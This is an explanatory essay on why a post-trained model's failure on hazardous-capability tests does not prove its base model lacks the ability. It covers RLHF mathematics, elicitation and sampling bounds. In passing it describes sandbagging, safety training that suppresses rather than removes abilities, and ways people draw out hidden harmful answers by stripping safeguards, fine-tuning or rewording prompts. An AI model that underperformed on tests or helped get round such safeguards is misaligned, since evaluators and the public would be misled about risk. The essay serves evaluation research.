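# Whether post-training evaluations can rule out hazardous capabilities in a base model

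## From a post-trained model's failure to a base model's inability

A large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Companies that build these models test them for hazardous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The tested model has normally gone through two phases of training. If it fails to show a hazardous capability, a developer may conclude that the model already lacked that capability after the first phase. That conclusion needs separate support because it concerns a different set of weights.

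### Pretraining and post-training

In the first phase, pretraining, the developer trains the model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field. The result is the base model, a language model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions, refuse requests or please raters. It can contain a great deal of knowledge about chemistry or programming and still be nearly useless to talk to. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows the base version of a small open model, Ministral-3-3B, treating an instruction as text to complete. Someone who types a question into such a model may well get back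 five more questions, because in exam papers one question is often followed by others.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on pairs of prompts and good responses, still by next-token prediction. Preference-based fine-tuning uses comparisons between outputs to raise the probability of those rated higher by people or a reward model, and lower the probability of the others. The older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a reward model on human judgements, then uses reinforcement learning to increase the scores that the reward model gives the language model's outputs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces preference judgements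 with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct or the code passes unit tests.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) documents an open training recipe that has these stages in that order and includes school and competition maths problems in its RLVR data. However, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in practice, describes a usual path for reasoning and agent models that omits preference tuning. For its V4 series, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate specialist models, each by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into one model by training it to imitate them. A negative result on one post-trained model therefore tests only one of many possible ways to post-train the base model.

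### How a hazardous-capability evaluation runs

To test whether a model could help with a biological weapon, evaluators use a proxy task that resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it, rather than having someone build a weapon. They try to get the model's best performance on the proxy, which is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual methods: prompts that encourage the model to break a problem into steps, access to a command line or the internet, generating many candidate answers and picking the best, and agent scaffolds, which are programs that loop the model through planning and revision. The evaluators then compare the model's score with a threshold at which the developer has committed to add safeguards or hold the model back. Because a model scores zero whether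 it refuses the task or is unable to do it, some evaluators test a helpful-only model, a version with refusal training left out or reversed.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets a demanding standard for capability evaluations. Clymer defines a capability evaluation as one that produces a numerical upper bound on the score that particular models will reach on a risk metric in a particular deployment. The metric could be the number of backdoors a model inserts into company code per month. Testers elicit the highest performance they can on a proxy task, then extrapolate from it to an upper bound on the metric.

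A benchmark score doesn't establish the most a model can do. If a model solves 12 of 100 problems, the 12% is its result on those problems, with that prompt and that number of attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that without an account of the elicitation, a claim about capability is only a claim about a testing configuration. Treating 12% as an upper limit requires an argument that no better method would have produced a higher score.

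Clymer argues for such ceilings by having a red team (testers who play the attacker) stand in for the people the developer worries about. The bound holds if the red team is at least as good as those people at getting dangerous work out of the model. A hundred full-time contractors are plausibly more numerous and more skilled than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists. But the argument requires the deployment to stay fixed. The developer has to re-run the evaluation as fine-tuning and scaffolding methods improve, and must still have the model on secure servers when a bad result comes in. Once the weights are public, the red team would have to stand in for roughly the whole machine-learning research community, and Clymer doubts that any developer could assemble such a team.

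### Why the base model matters

Most people use only the post-trained model, through a chat window or an API. The base model still matters because people can build other models from it.

Some developers publish the base model itself. DeepSeek released the base weights of V4-Pro and V4-Flash alongside the post-trained ones, under the permissive MIT licence. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open model projects, describes how users routinely fine-tune or distil a base model and share the derivative. Publishing only the post-trained weights gives limited protection, because users can strip the safety constraints from any model whose weights they hold, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains.

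Closed weights can leak. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite expert opinion that determined states could steal the weights of frontier models. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, also point to insiders and to fine-tuning access, which requires no theft. Some companies sell customers the ability to fine-tune a closed model on their own data and use the resulting copy, without giving them the weights. Research has shown that customers can get past the moderation on these services, so they may recover abilities that the safety training had hidden.

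In the most ordinary case, developers post-train the same base model again, with no adversary involved. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers had spent most of their cluster time on pretraining, gave it fairly light post-training, and planned more extensive post-training of the same base model. If the lightly post-trained version failed at a hazardous task, that would be poor evidence about the later version unless it was also evidence about the base model.

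### When a base model has an ability

It is not obvious what it means for a program that only continues text to have an ability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and they focus mostly on making "tried" precise. They also separate competence from performance. Someone who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery may fail to do so in bad light without having lost the skill. Similarly, a bare instruction gives a base model very poor conditions for showing what it can do, so failing under those conditions does not show that it lacks the ability.

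A suitable definition for base models is that a model has an ability if a little added information makes the ability appear. That information may be a prompt, a few worked examples or a light round of further training. The definition follows a proposal in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026). The paper measures the added information in bits and finds that a few kilobytes are often enough.

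The word "little" matters because a prompt that contains the answer proves nothing about the model's ability. In an example from Harding and Sharadin, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 plus 34. The correct answer comes from whoever wrote the prompt. But if no help were allowed, nearly every base model would count as incapable of nearly everything. Where to draw the line is partly a matter of choice, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to name a cut-off. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) has a stricter rule. It counts an ability as latent if prompting or steering (direct intervention on the model's internal activity) brings it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. That rule is too strict for hazards, because anyone who holds the base weights can train them, and a malicious user has no reason to stop at prompts.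 A claim of inability should therefore state how much data and computing failed to produce the ability.

### The four premises

On that definition, a developer who moves from "our post-trained model failed" to "the base model lacks the ability" relies on four premises:

1. Post-training did not hide the ability.
2. The evaluators drew enough samples to catch the ability if it shows only rarely.
3. Their elicitation was as good as anything others could later apply.
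4. The proxy task tracks the hazard, so that a model which fails the one could not contribute to the other.

Refusal is only the most visible way post-training can hide a capability. Redwood Research's analysis also covers sandbagging (strategic underperformance on a test), an aversion to harmful tasks that remains even in a helpful-only model, and imitation of humans, where a model gives the answer a person would give instead of the best one it could produce. Imitation is easy to overlook because the output looks like an honest attempt.

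The number of samples matters because evaluators usually draw a model's outputs at random from its probabilities. If the dangerous answer turns up once in a thousand attempts, a hundred attempts will miss it about nine times in ten. If post-training then makes that answer a hundred times rarer without erasing it, evaluators need roughly a hundred times as many samples to have the same chance of seeing it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, applied statistical tests to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative findings rested on too little evidence for the policy claims attached to them. Even a clean record over as many samples as is feasible provides only limited evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds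 towards acceptable risk.

Elicitation has often missed capabilities that models had. On CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory bug. Barnett and Thiergart report that Project Naptime raised this to 71% on a single attempt, and 100% with several, by building a better scaffold around the same model without changing its weights. AISI cites research that estimates the gains from elicitation are comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists "capability overhang", meaning abilities that a model has and researchers do not know about, among the limits of evaluation. *The Elicitation Game* adds that such abilities have sometimes been discovered long after a model's release. This is a problem for developers because "anything others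 could later apply" includes methods that nobody has invented yet.

A proxy task can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions. That error doesn't weaken a claim of inability, because it overstates the danger. The concern is that a proxy task could understate it. Barnett and Thiergart say this could happen if the tasks are too narrow or if a less constrained setting allows approaches the testers never tried.

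A success needs far less support than a failure. If the model completes the task, it can do the task, however clumsy the prompt and however few the attempts. The main exceptions, as Harding and Sharadin point out, are luck and memorised answers, and testing the model on fresh variants of the task makes both much less likely. Post-training may also have added the ability instead of uncovering it. In that case the base model may have lacked the ability under a tight budget, but anyone with the base weights and the same training recipe can still produce a model that has it.

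A post-trained model's failure shows that the base model lacks the capability only if all four premises hold. A developer who is 90% confident in each premise, and treats them as independent, should be about 66% confident that all four hold.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities within the current paradigm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the milder claim that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Clymer calls the effectiveness of elicitation a messy empirical question, which leaves open the possibility that it works well in some cases. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, at least for misuse by people. Barnett and Thiergart allow that evaluators could in principle assess the misuse of an existing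 model if they were better than every attacker at finding its dangerous abilities and if attackers could not get the weights. Clymer's substitution argument rests on much the same conditions. These conditions are hardest to meet for claims about base models, because attackers may have the weights on their own machines and be able to apply methods developed after the evaluation.

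## How preference-based fine-tuning changes a base model's probabilities

The first of the four premises is that post-training did not hide the ability. In preference-based fine-tuning, the usual training objective has a known best solution, which relates the probability of every response after training to its probability before. This gives an exact description of what hiding an ability would look like.

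### The objective and its solution

Let x be a prompt and y a complete response to it. The model that enters this stage of training gives the response a probability π₀(y|x), which reads "the probability of y given x". The model that comes out gives it π(y|x). The reward r(x,y) is the score that a reward model assigns to the response. The developer looks for the π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

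Here E[r(x,y)] is the average reward of responses sampled from π. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model π₀, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses sampled from π. The divergence is zero when the two models' distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat. β is the gain in average reward needed to justify each nat of drift.

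Without the KL penalty, the optimal model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse. Researchers have seen milder versions in translation, summarisation and code generation, where the text became less fluent and less varied.

The solution takes four steps. First, write both terms as one sum over all possible responses:

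J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · [r(x,y) − β · ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))]

Second, take −β outside the sum and move the reward inside the logarithm, since r(x,y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x,y)/β):

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y|x) · ln(π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)))

This is almost a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the terms π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. Third, call their sum Z(x) and divide by it, which gives a proper distribution:

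π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Fourth, put π* back into the objective:

J(π) = β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best solution. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum, because its loss comes from solving this formula for the reward.

Z(x) drops out when one compares two responses, a and b, to the same prompt:

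π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = (π₀(a|x) / π₀(b|x)) · exp((r(x,a) − r(x,b))/β)

Fine-tuning multiplies the ratio between two responses' probabilities by a factor that depends only on the difference in their rewards. If rewards are finite, that factor is never zero, so a response that had some probability before training keeps some afterwards.

If two responses earn the same reward, training does not change the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose that one in five of a base model's attempts at a hazardous question is competent, and that the reward model penalises all attempts equally. In the ideal case, training makes the attempts rarer but one in five is still competent, so the model is less likely to attempt the task but no worse at it.

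The "never zero" result alone is not evidence that a model has an ability, because the function that turns a language model's internal scores into token probabilities never returns exactly zero. Every string of text therefore has some probability under every such model, including one with random weights. The relevant quantities are how large the probability was before fine-tuning and how far fine-tuning has lowered it.

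### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, the factor exp(r(x,y)/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. In their example, β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the starting model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) describes alignment in general as conditioning the base model on evidence about what people prefer.

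On this reading, training reweights responses that the prior already contained rather than creating new ones. Korbak and colleagues also describe a target distribution that gives some texts zero probability. To require that a dialogue system never produce a curse word, a developer could multiply the probability of each text by 0 if it contains one and by 1 if it doesn't. This amounts to giving texts with curse words an infinitely negative reward. Reward models return finite scores, however, and a trained network could only approach such a target anyway, because its probabilities cannot be exactly zero.

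### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a base model gives a competent hazardous answer to a prompt 5% of the time. Training starts from this model, every such answer gets the same low reward, and every other response gets the same higher reward. The gap between the two rewards, divided by β, is 10.

The odds of a hazardous answer before training are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Training multiplies them by exp(−10), about 0.000045, which reduces the rate to about 2.4 in a million. An evaluator who draws 1,000 samples has a 1 − (1 − 0.0000024)^1000 chance, or about 0.24%, of seeing at least one hazardous answer. More than 99.7% of such evaluations would therefore find none, even though the base model still gives a hazardous answer once in every 20 attempts on average.

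The ratio of the reward gap to β can reach 10 even when raters only moderately prefer the safe response. Developers usually train reward models on the Bradley–Terry assumption, under which the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is 1/(1 + exp(−gap in reward)). A gap of one unit therefore means that raters prefer the safe response about 73% of the time. If β is 0.1, that gap is enough to make the ratio 10.

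The same arithmetic for other gaps gives the following figures, all starting from a rate of 5%:

| Reward gap divided by β | Rate after training | Chance that 1,000 samples show it | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 20 | almost 100% | 0 nats |
| 2 | 1 in 140 | 99.9% | 0.030 nats |
| 5 | 1 in 2,800 | 30% | 0.049 nats |
| 10 | 1 in 420,000 | 0.24% | 0.051 nats |
| 15 | 1 in 62 million | 0.0016% | 0.051 nats |

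Raising the gap from 5 to 15 makes the behaviour about 20,000 times rarer but hardly changes the KL divergence. Even removing the behaviour completely would give a divergence of only −ln(0.95), or 0.051 nats, because the training only has to spread 5% of the probability over responses that already held 95%. A small measured divergence between two models therefore does not guarantee that a rare behaviour has kept its old rate.

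A KL penalty constrains amplification much more than suppression. Raising a one-in-a-million behaviour to near certainty requires a KL divergence of about ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, some 270 times as much as the suppression described above. A reward gap of 10 times β in the behaviour's favour would raise its probability only to about 2%.

Because of this asymmetry, an evaluator who finds that a model trained this way almost never gives a hazardous answer can't tell from that whether the base model gave it often or hardly ever. But if the trained model gives the answer reliably, the base model's rate was probably not tiny, because the penalty would then have kept the trained model's rate low.

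The asymmetry also explains why someone who holds the base weights has an advantage. Making the behaviour in the example nearly certain takes a change of about 12.9 nats from the suppressed model, but only 3.0 from the base model. These figures measure how much a model's outputs change, and they do not convert directly into training examples or hours of computing.

### Where the formula stops

The formula describes the best possible model under the objective, which real training only approximates. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between two possible failures, a target that poorly reflects what people want and training that doesn't reach the target.

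Reward model errors can change the worked example a good deal, because it assumes that every hazardous answer gets the low reward. The people whose judgements reward models are trained on often disagree. In two well-known RLHF projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. Suppose that the reward model misclassifies 1% of the hazardous answers as ordinary ones. The total rate of hazardous answers after training is then about 1 in 1,900 instead of 1 in 420,000, and an evaluator who draws 1,000 samples has about a 41% chance of seeing at least one. Nearly all the hazardous answers found this way would be ones that the reward model had misclassified.

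The second problem arises partly because reinforcement learning on language models usually learns from responses that the model itself samples. When an answer appears only once in 420,000 attempts, the training run will hardly ever sample it and so will rarely penalise it. The real rate may therefore settle well above the ideal one. Korbak and colleagues also admit that their account doesn't explain why the average reward during RLHF rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

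The formula also applies to each prompt separately, so it gives no information about prompts outside the finite set that developers train on. Training can transfer unevenly to those prompts. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) used supervised fine-tuning to train a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, 13 of which showed how to refuse a harmful request in whole or in part. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. Current developers use far more than 13 such examples, but a hazard evaluation contains many unusual prompts that the model was never trained on.

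Some recipes leave out the KL term. The ideal solution is then the collapsed one, which gives zero probability to every response below the top score. Actual training runs seem to stay much closer to the starting model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, with a reward for success and no explicit KL penalty. The model improved on each task while its scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. When they used supervised fine-tuning to reach the same level on the new task, the model lost more of its earlier abilities. They attribute the difference to the source of the training examples. Reinforcement learning samples them from the model itself, so it works with responses that already have a fair probability, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards arbitrary text.

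Forgetting by itself makes it harder to infer a base model's abilities from its post-trained version. A post-trained model can fail at a task because fine-tuning on something else damaged the ability, even if it had no safety training. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, very closely in a toy experiment and less closely in language models. They did not train any model to refuse, so their result does not show how much damage refusal training does.

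Finally, π₀ is often not the base model, because RLHF usually comes after supervised fine-tuning, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The penalty then applies to departures from the fine-tuned model. If supervised fine-tuning has already cut the probability of the hazardous answer from 5% to 0.5%, the same reward gap cuts it to about 1 in 4.4 million. The formula describes only the second reduction.

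### Evidence that the change is shallow

Training could reweight a model's responses by changing a little of the model or a lot. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (their word for supervised fine-tuning and RLHF) teaches it which format to use with people.

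To test this, they trained LIMA without reinforcement learning on 750 questions and answers from community websites and similar sources, plus others, most of which they wrote by hand. People who compared LIMA's responses with GPT-4's on 300 prompts judged LIMA's equal or better 43% of the time, and 65% of the time when the comparison was with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA could hold a conversation even though its training data contained none, and adding 30 dialogues improved this ability markedly.

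This supports the hypothesis only indirectly. It shows that a little training can make a base model pleasant and useful to talk to, but it doesn't rule out that more training does much more. Raters who pick the better of two responses also judge style, not just substance.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the token probabilities of a base model and its post-trained version, Llama-2-chat. They had Llama-2-chat respond to 1,000 prompts, always taking its most likely token. At every position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the token Llama-2-chat had chosen. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%.

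The tokens that fell outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or part of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The base model would also have chosen most of the words that carried the facts of an answer. The two models disagreed most at the start of a response and less as it went on. Two other pairs of models gave similar results, though both post-trained models had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. *Nudging* (2024) repeated the comparison on more models, including Llama-2-70b and Gemma-2-27b, and found that base and post-trained models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain.

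Two models can have agreement percentages as high as these and still behave very differently over a whole response. The base model sees the post-trained model's text up to each position, and that text already contains the decisive choices. After a response has opened with an apology, for example, a base model can predict the rest of the refusal without any safety training. Agreement at 92% of positions therefore does not mean that the base model would have written 92% of the response by itself. In a 200-token response, the remaining 8% is 16 tokens, and if the base model gave each of them a probability of 10%, its chance of producing that exact text would be at most one in ten thousand trillion. The same answer could be much more likely than that, because many other texts could express it.

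*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compares a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with versions trained on maths by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In one version, token probabilities were almost unchanged at over 98% of positions. In another, trained without a KL penalty, the figure was over 83%. The base model then wrote solutions to competition problems, with tokens from the first trained version substituted only where the two models differed strongly. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, about 38 per response, raised accuracy from about 8% to over 25%, roughly what the trained model scored alone. In the reverse experiment, about 30 tokens from the base model were enough to bring the trained model back down to 8%. RLVR can therefore change performance substantially by changing few tokens, though whether it adds abilities or amplifies existing ones is disputed.

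Supervised fine-tuning altered many more positions in the same study. The idea that post-training makes only small changes is therefore more accurate for reinforcement learning than for post-training as a whole.

### Safety behaviour and mathematics

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) asked how much of post-training they could reproduce by changing only a model's last layer, a linear layer that turns the output of the earlier layers into scores for the next token. They froze the rest of a Llama-2 base model and trained this layer to imitate the outputs of Llama-2-chat. This can change which words the model produces, but the earlier layers still process any given text exactly as before.

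The new last layer was enough for safety. On a benchmark of harmful questions, the 7-billion-parameter base model gave harmful answers 66% of the time and the 13-billion-parameter one 80% of the time. With the new layer, both rates fell to zero, the same as the chat models. Toxic output also fell to zero.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the new last layer produced only part of the chat model's gain. The smaller base model solved 3.7% of the problems, the chat model 23.0%, and the base model with the new last layer 14.0%. Averaged across the two model sizes, the new layer recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. Some of the mathematical gain came from format, because a model that sets out its steps in order makes fewer mistakes. The rest was more like real calculation. In one example, the modified model set out a shopping problem correctly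 and got every intermediate cost right, but added the three costs wrongly.

This evidence for shallowness bears most directly on hazard evaluations. If an edit to the last layer can produce perfect scores on a safety benchmark, a model with such scores may still compute everything it needs for a harmful answer. The experiment shows that shallow training would have been enough to produce these scores, but it does not prove that Llama-2-chat's own safety training was equally shallow. Determining what that training did requires evidence from inside the network.

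The same experiment gives a reason to doubt a base model's own rate of harmful answers. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples, that rate rose from 66% to 84%. A likely explanation is that the base model sometimes failed to answer at all, and that training it in the answer format fixed this.

### The critics' case

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Performance kept rising with the number of examples, following a power law.

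They then sorted the errors in the mathematics and multi-step questions by type. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the training sets grew, and this decline accounted for nearly all the improvement in the totals.

A second comparison exposed a weakness in the original evidence by showing that preference ratings can measure style and miss differences in ability. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test, and the maths-trained model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the two models' answers side by side, as in the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time.

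The critics also found that post-training can help a model take in new knowledge. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended. A copy of the model they first trained in multi-step reasoning learned and used the new facts better than the base model did.

How much this weakens the hypothesis depends on what counts as having an ability. Going from 14.7% to 46.5% took only 1,000 examples better suited to the task. If that counts as only a little added information, the base model already had the ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute much of the dispute to such undefined terms. They point out that supporters have used three different measures of "superficial" (few training examples, few changed parameters, or a prompt alone), and they restate the hypothesis in terms of task complexity so that all three can be compared on one scale.

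Whichever side of the dispute is right, a developer can't use a negative test result to rule out a capability in the base model. If post-training is shallow, training a model to refuse leaves the ability in place. If it is deep, a model trained for conversation is a poor guide to what the same base model could do after training on the task itself. The 14.7% would have been a serious underestimate of what Llama-3-8B could reach with the same number of examples.

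The critics' experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show that preference-based fine-tuning adds much. Lambert says this stage mostly changes style and improves capabilities less, and he attributes the larger gains on checkable tasks to RLVR. After ChatGPT appeared, many papers claimed to match RLHF with a small amount of instruction tuning, but according to Lambert, later work repeatedly showed that strong models need the full preference-tuning stage.

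The gap between base and post-trained models also appears to have been widening. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) measured how well models predict people's behaviour, and found that the base version beat its post-trained counterpart in almost every direct comparison. The average effects were small, but the gap grew across successive generations of Qwen models. The token comparison by Lin and colleagues used Llama-2, so its percentages may be too high for a current model. A developer who wants to rely on post-training being shallow would have to repeat that token comparison on its own base and post-trained models.

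## What failed samples prove, and how rarer outputs are estimated

In the worked example, fine-tuning made a hazardous answer so rare that most evaluators who drew 1,000 samples would never see it. A real evaluator does not know the true rate and has to infer from the failed samples which rates could have produced them.

### What a run of failures rules out

Call a sample a success if it contains a competent hazardous answer. If each sample succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%:

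p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand failures give a bound of 0.3%, about 1,250 times the true rate in the worked example. To get a bound of one in a million, an evaluator needs about three million samples with no successes.

A 95% confidence bound means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record this long would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator believed before the test. A record of n clean samples is strong evidence against rates well above 1/n, but almost no evidence against rates well below it. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that an average of zero successes does not help distinguish a probability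 of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. With 1,000 samples, a clean record is more than 99.9999% likely in both cases.

The bound also applies only to the model that produced the samples. To say anything about the base model, the evaluator has to undo the effect of fine-tuning. In the worked example, fine-tuning divided the odds of a hazardous answer by about 22,000. Multiplying the odds at the bound by the same factor gives the highest base-model rate that the failures leave open:

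| Failures, no successes | 95% bound for the fine-tuned model | Corresponding bound for the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 87% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 40% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.00010% | 2.2% |

A thousand failed samples are therefore compatible with a base model that gives the hazardous answer almost every time. Even this table relies on two optimistic assumptions, that every hazardous answer received the same penalty and that the evaluator knows how large it was. An evaluator who doesn't know the penalty can't calculate the last column.

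Sampling temperature and grader errors can weaken the bound further. At a sampling temperature of zero, the model always picks its most likely token, so a thousand answers to one prompt are identical and n is 1. If the grader (a person or another model) recognises only half of the competent answers, the bound doubles, because the grader records the other half as failures.

### What pass@k adds

Researchers often report repeated attempts as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem succeeds. For a problem with success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. One could estimate it by putting the observed share of successes in place of p, but that estimate is too low on average. The unbiased estimator starts from n attempts, of which c succeeded, with n at least as large as k:

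pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices in which every attempt failed. The formula gives the share of groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. With ten attempts and one success, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%, because half of the groups of five include the successful attempt. Using the observed success rate of 10% as p in 1 − (1 − p)^5 would give 41%.

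If c is zero, the two counts are equal and the estimate is zero for every k up to n. This zero adds no information beyond the failures themselves. The 95% upper bound on pass@k after n failures is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). After 1,000 failures, the bound is 26% for k = 100 and 95% for k = 1,000. An evaluator could therefore correctly report an estimated pass@1000 of zero for a model that would succeed at least once in 19 of every 20 batches of 1,000 samples.

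The estimator cannot be used when k is larger than n, because n attempts contain no groups of k. No other formula can give an unbiased estimate either, because the expected value of anything computed from n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, and pass@k is a polynomial of degree k. Any figure for k beyond n therefore depends on an added assumption about the success rate. This limit matters when comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, because those comparisons often use pass@k at large k.

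### When prompts differ

So far every sample has had the same chance of success. In a real evaluation the samples come from many prompts, and each prompt has its own elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled output shows the tested behaviour. Pooling the samples bounds the average of these probabilities, which can be tiny even when the probability for one prompt is high.

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 elicits the behaviour half the time and the others never do. The average rate is 0.005%. An evaluator who tries 1,000 prompts once each has about a 5% chance of seeing the behaviour. With 100,000 prompts, the chance is about 99%. The bound of 0.3% after 1,000 clean samples still holds for the average rate across prompts, but someone who has found the one prompt that works needs only two attempts on average.

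Spending the same 1,000 samples on fewer prompts makes detection less likely in this case. Ten prompts with 100 samples each would include a bad prompt only about 0.1% of the time. But if every prompt has a small chance of success, taking many samples from one prompt works as well as taking one sample from each of many prompts. An evaluator who doesn't know which situation applies needs varied prompts and multiple samples from each.

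Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much repeated sampling can reveal. They gave five small models with safety training 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak (wording designed to defeat the safeguards). When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, a judge model rated the answer harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

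The judge may have flagged some of these answers by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm in 10,000 samples. But if it erred equally often on all five models, the Olmo result implies that false alarms could account for at most about 18% of requests on any of them. In that case, most of the increase for Llama-3.1-8B is real. The increase shows how often refusals lapse, but a model that fails to refuse may still be unable to answer a difficult technical question competently.

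The wording of a prompt mattered as much as the number of samples. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each, without trying to trick the tested model. The rewrites often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about five in a trillion with the original wording to 1.5 in a thousand with the most harmful rewrite. Sampling only the original wording would not have revealed this increase.

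### When a task has several steps

Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right 30% of the time, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The model then completes the whole task with probability 0.3^10, or about six times in a million attempts. An evaluator who runs the full task 1,000 times has only a 0.6% chance of seeing a success.

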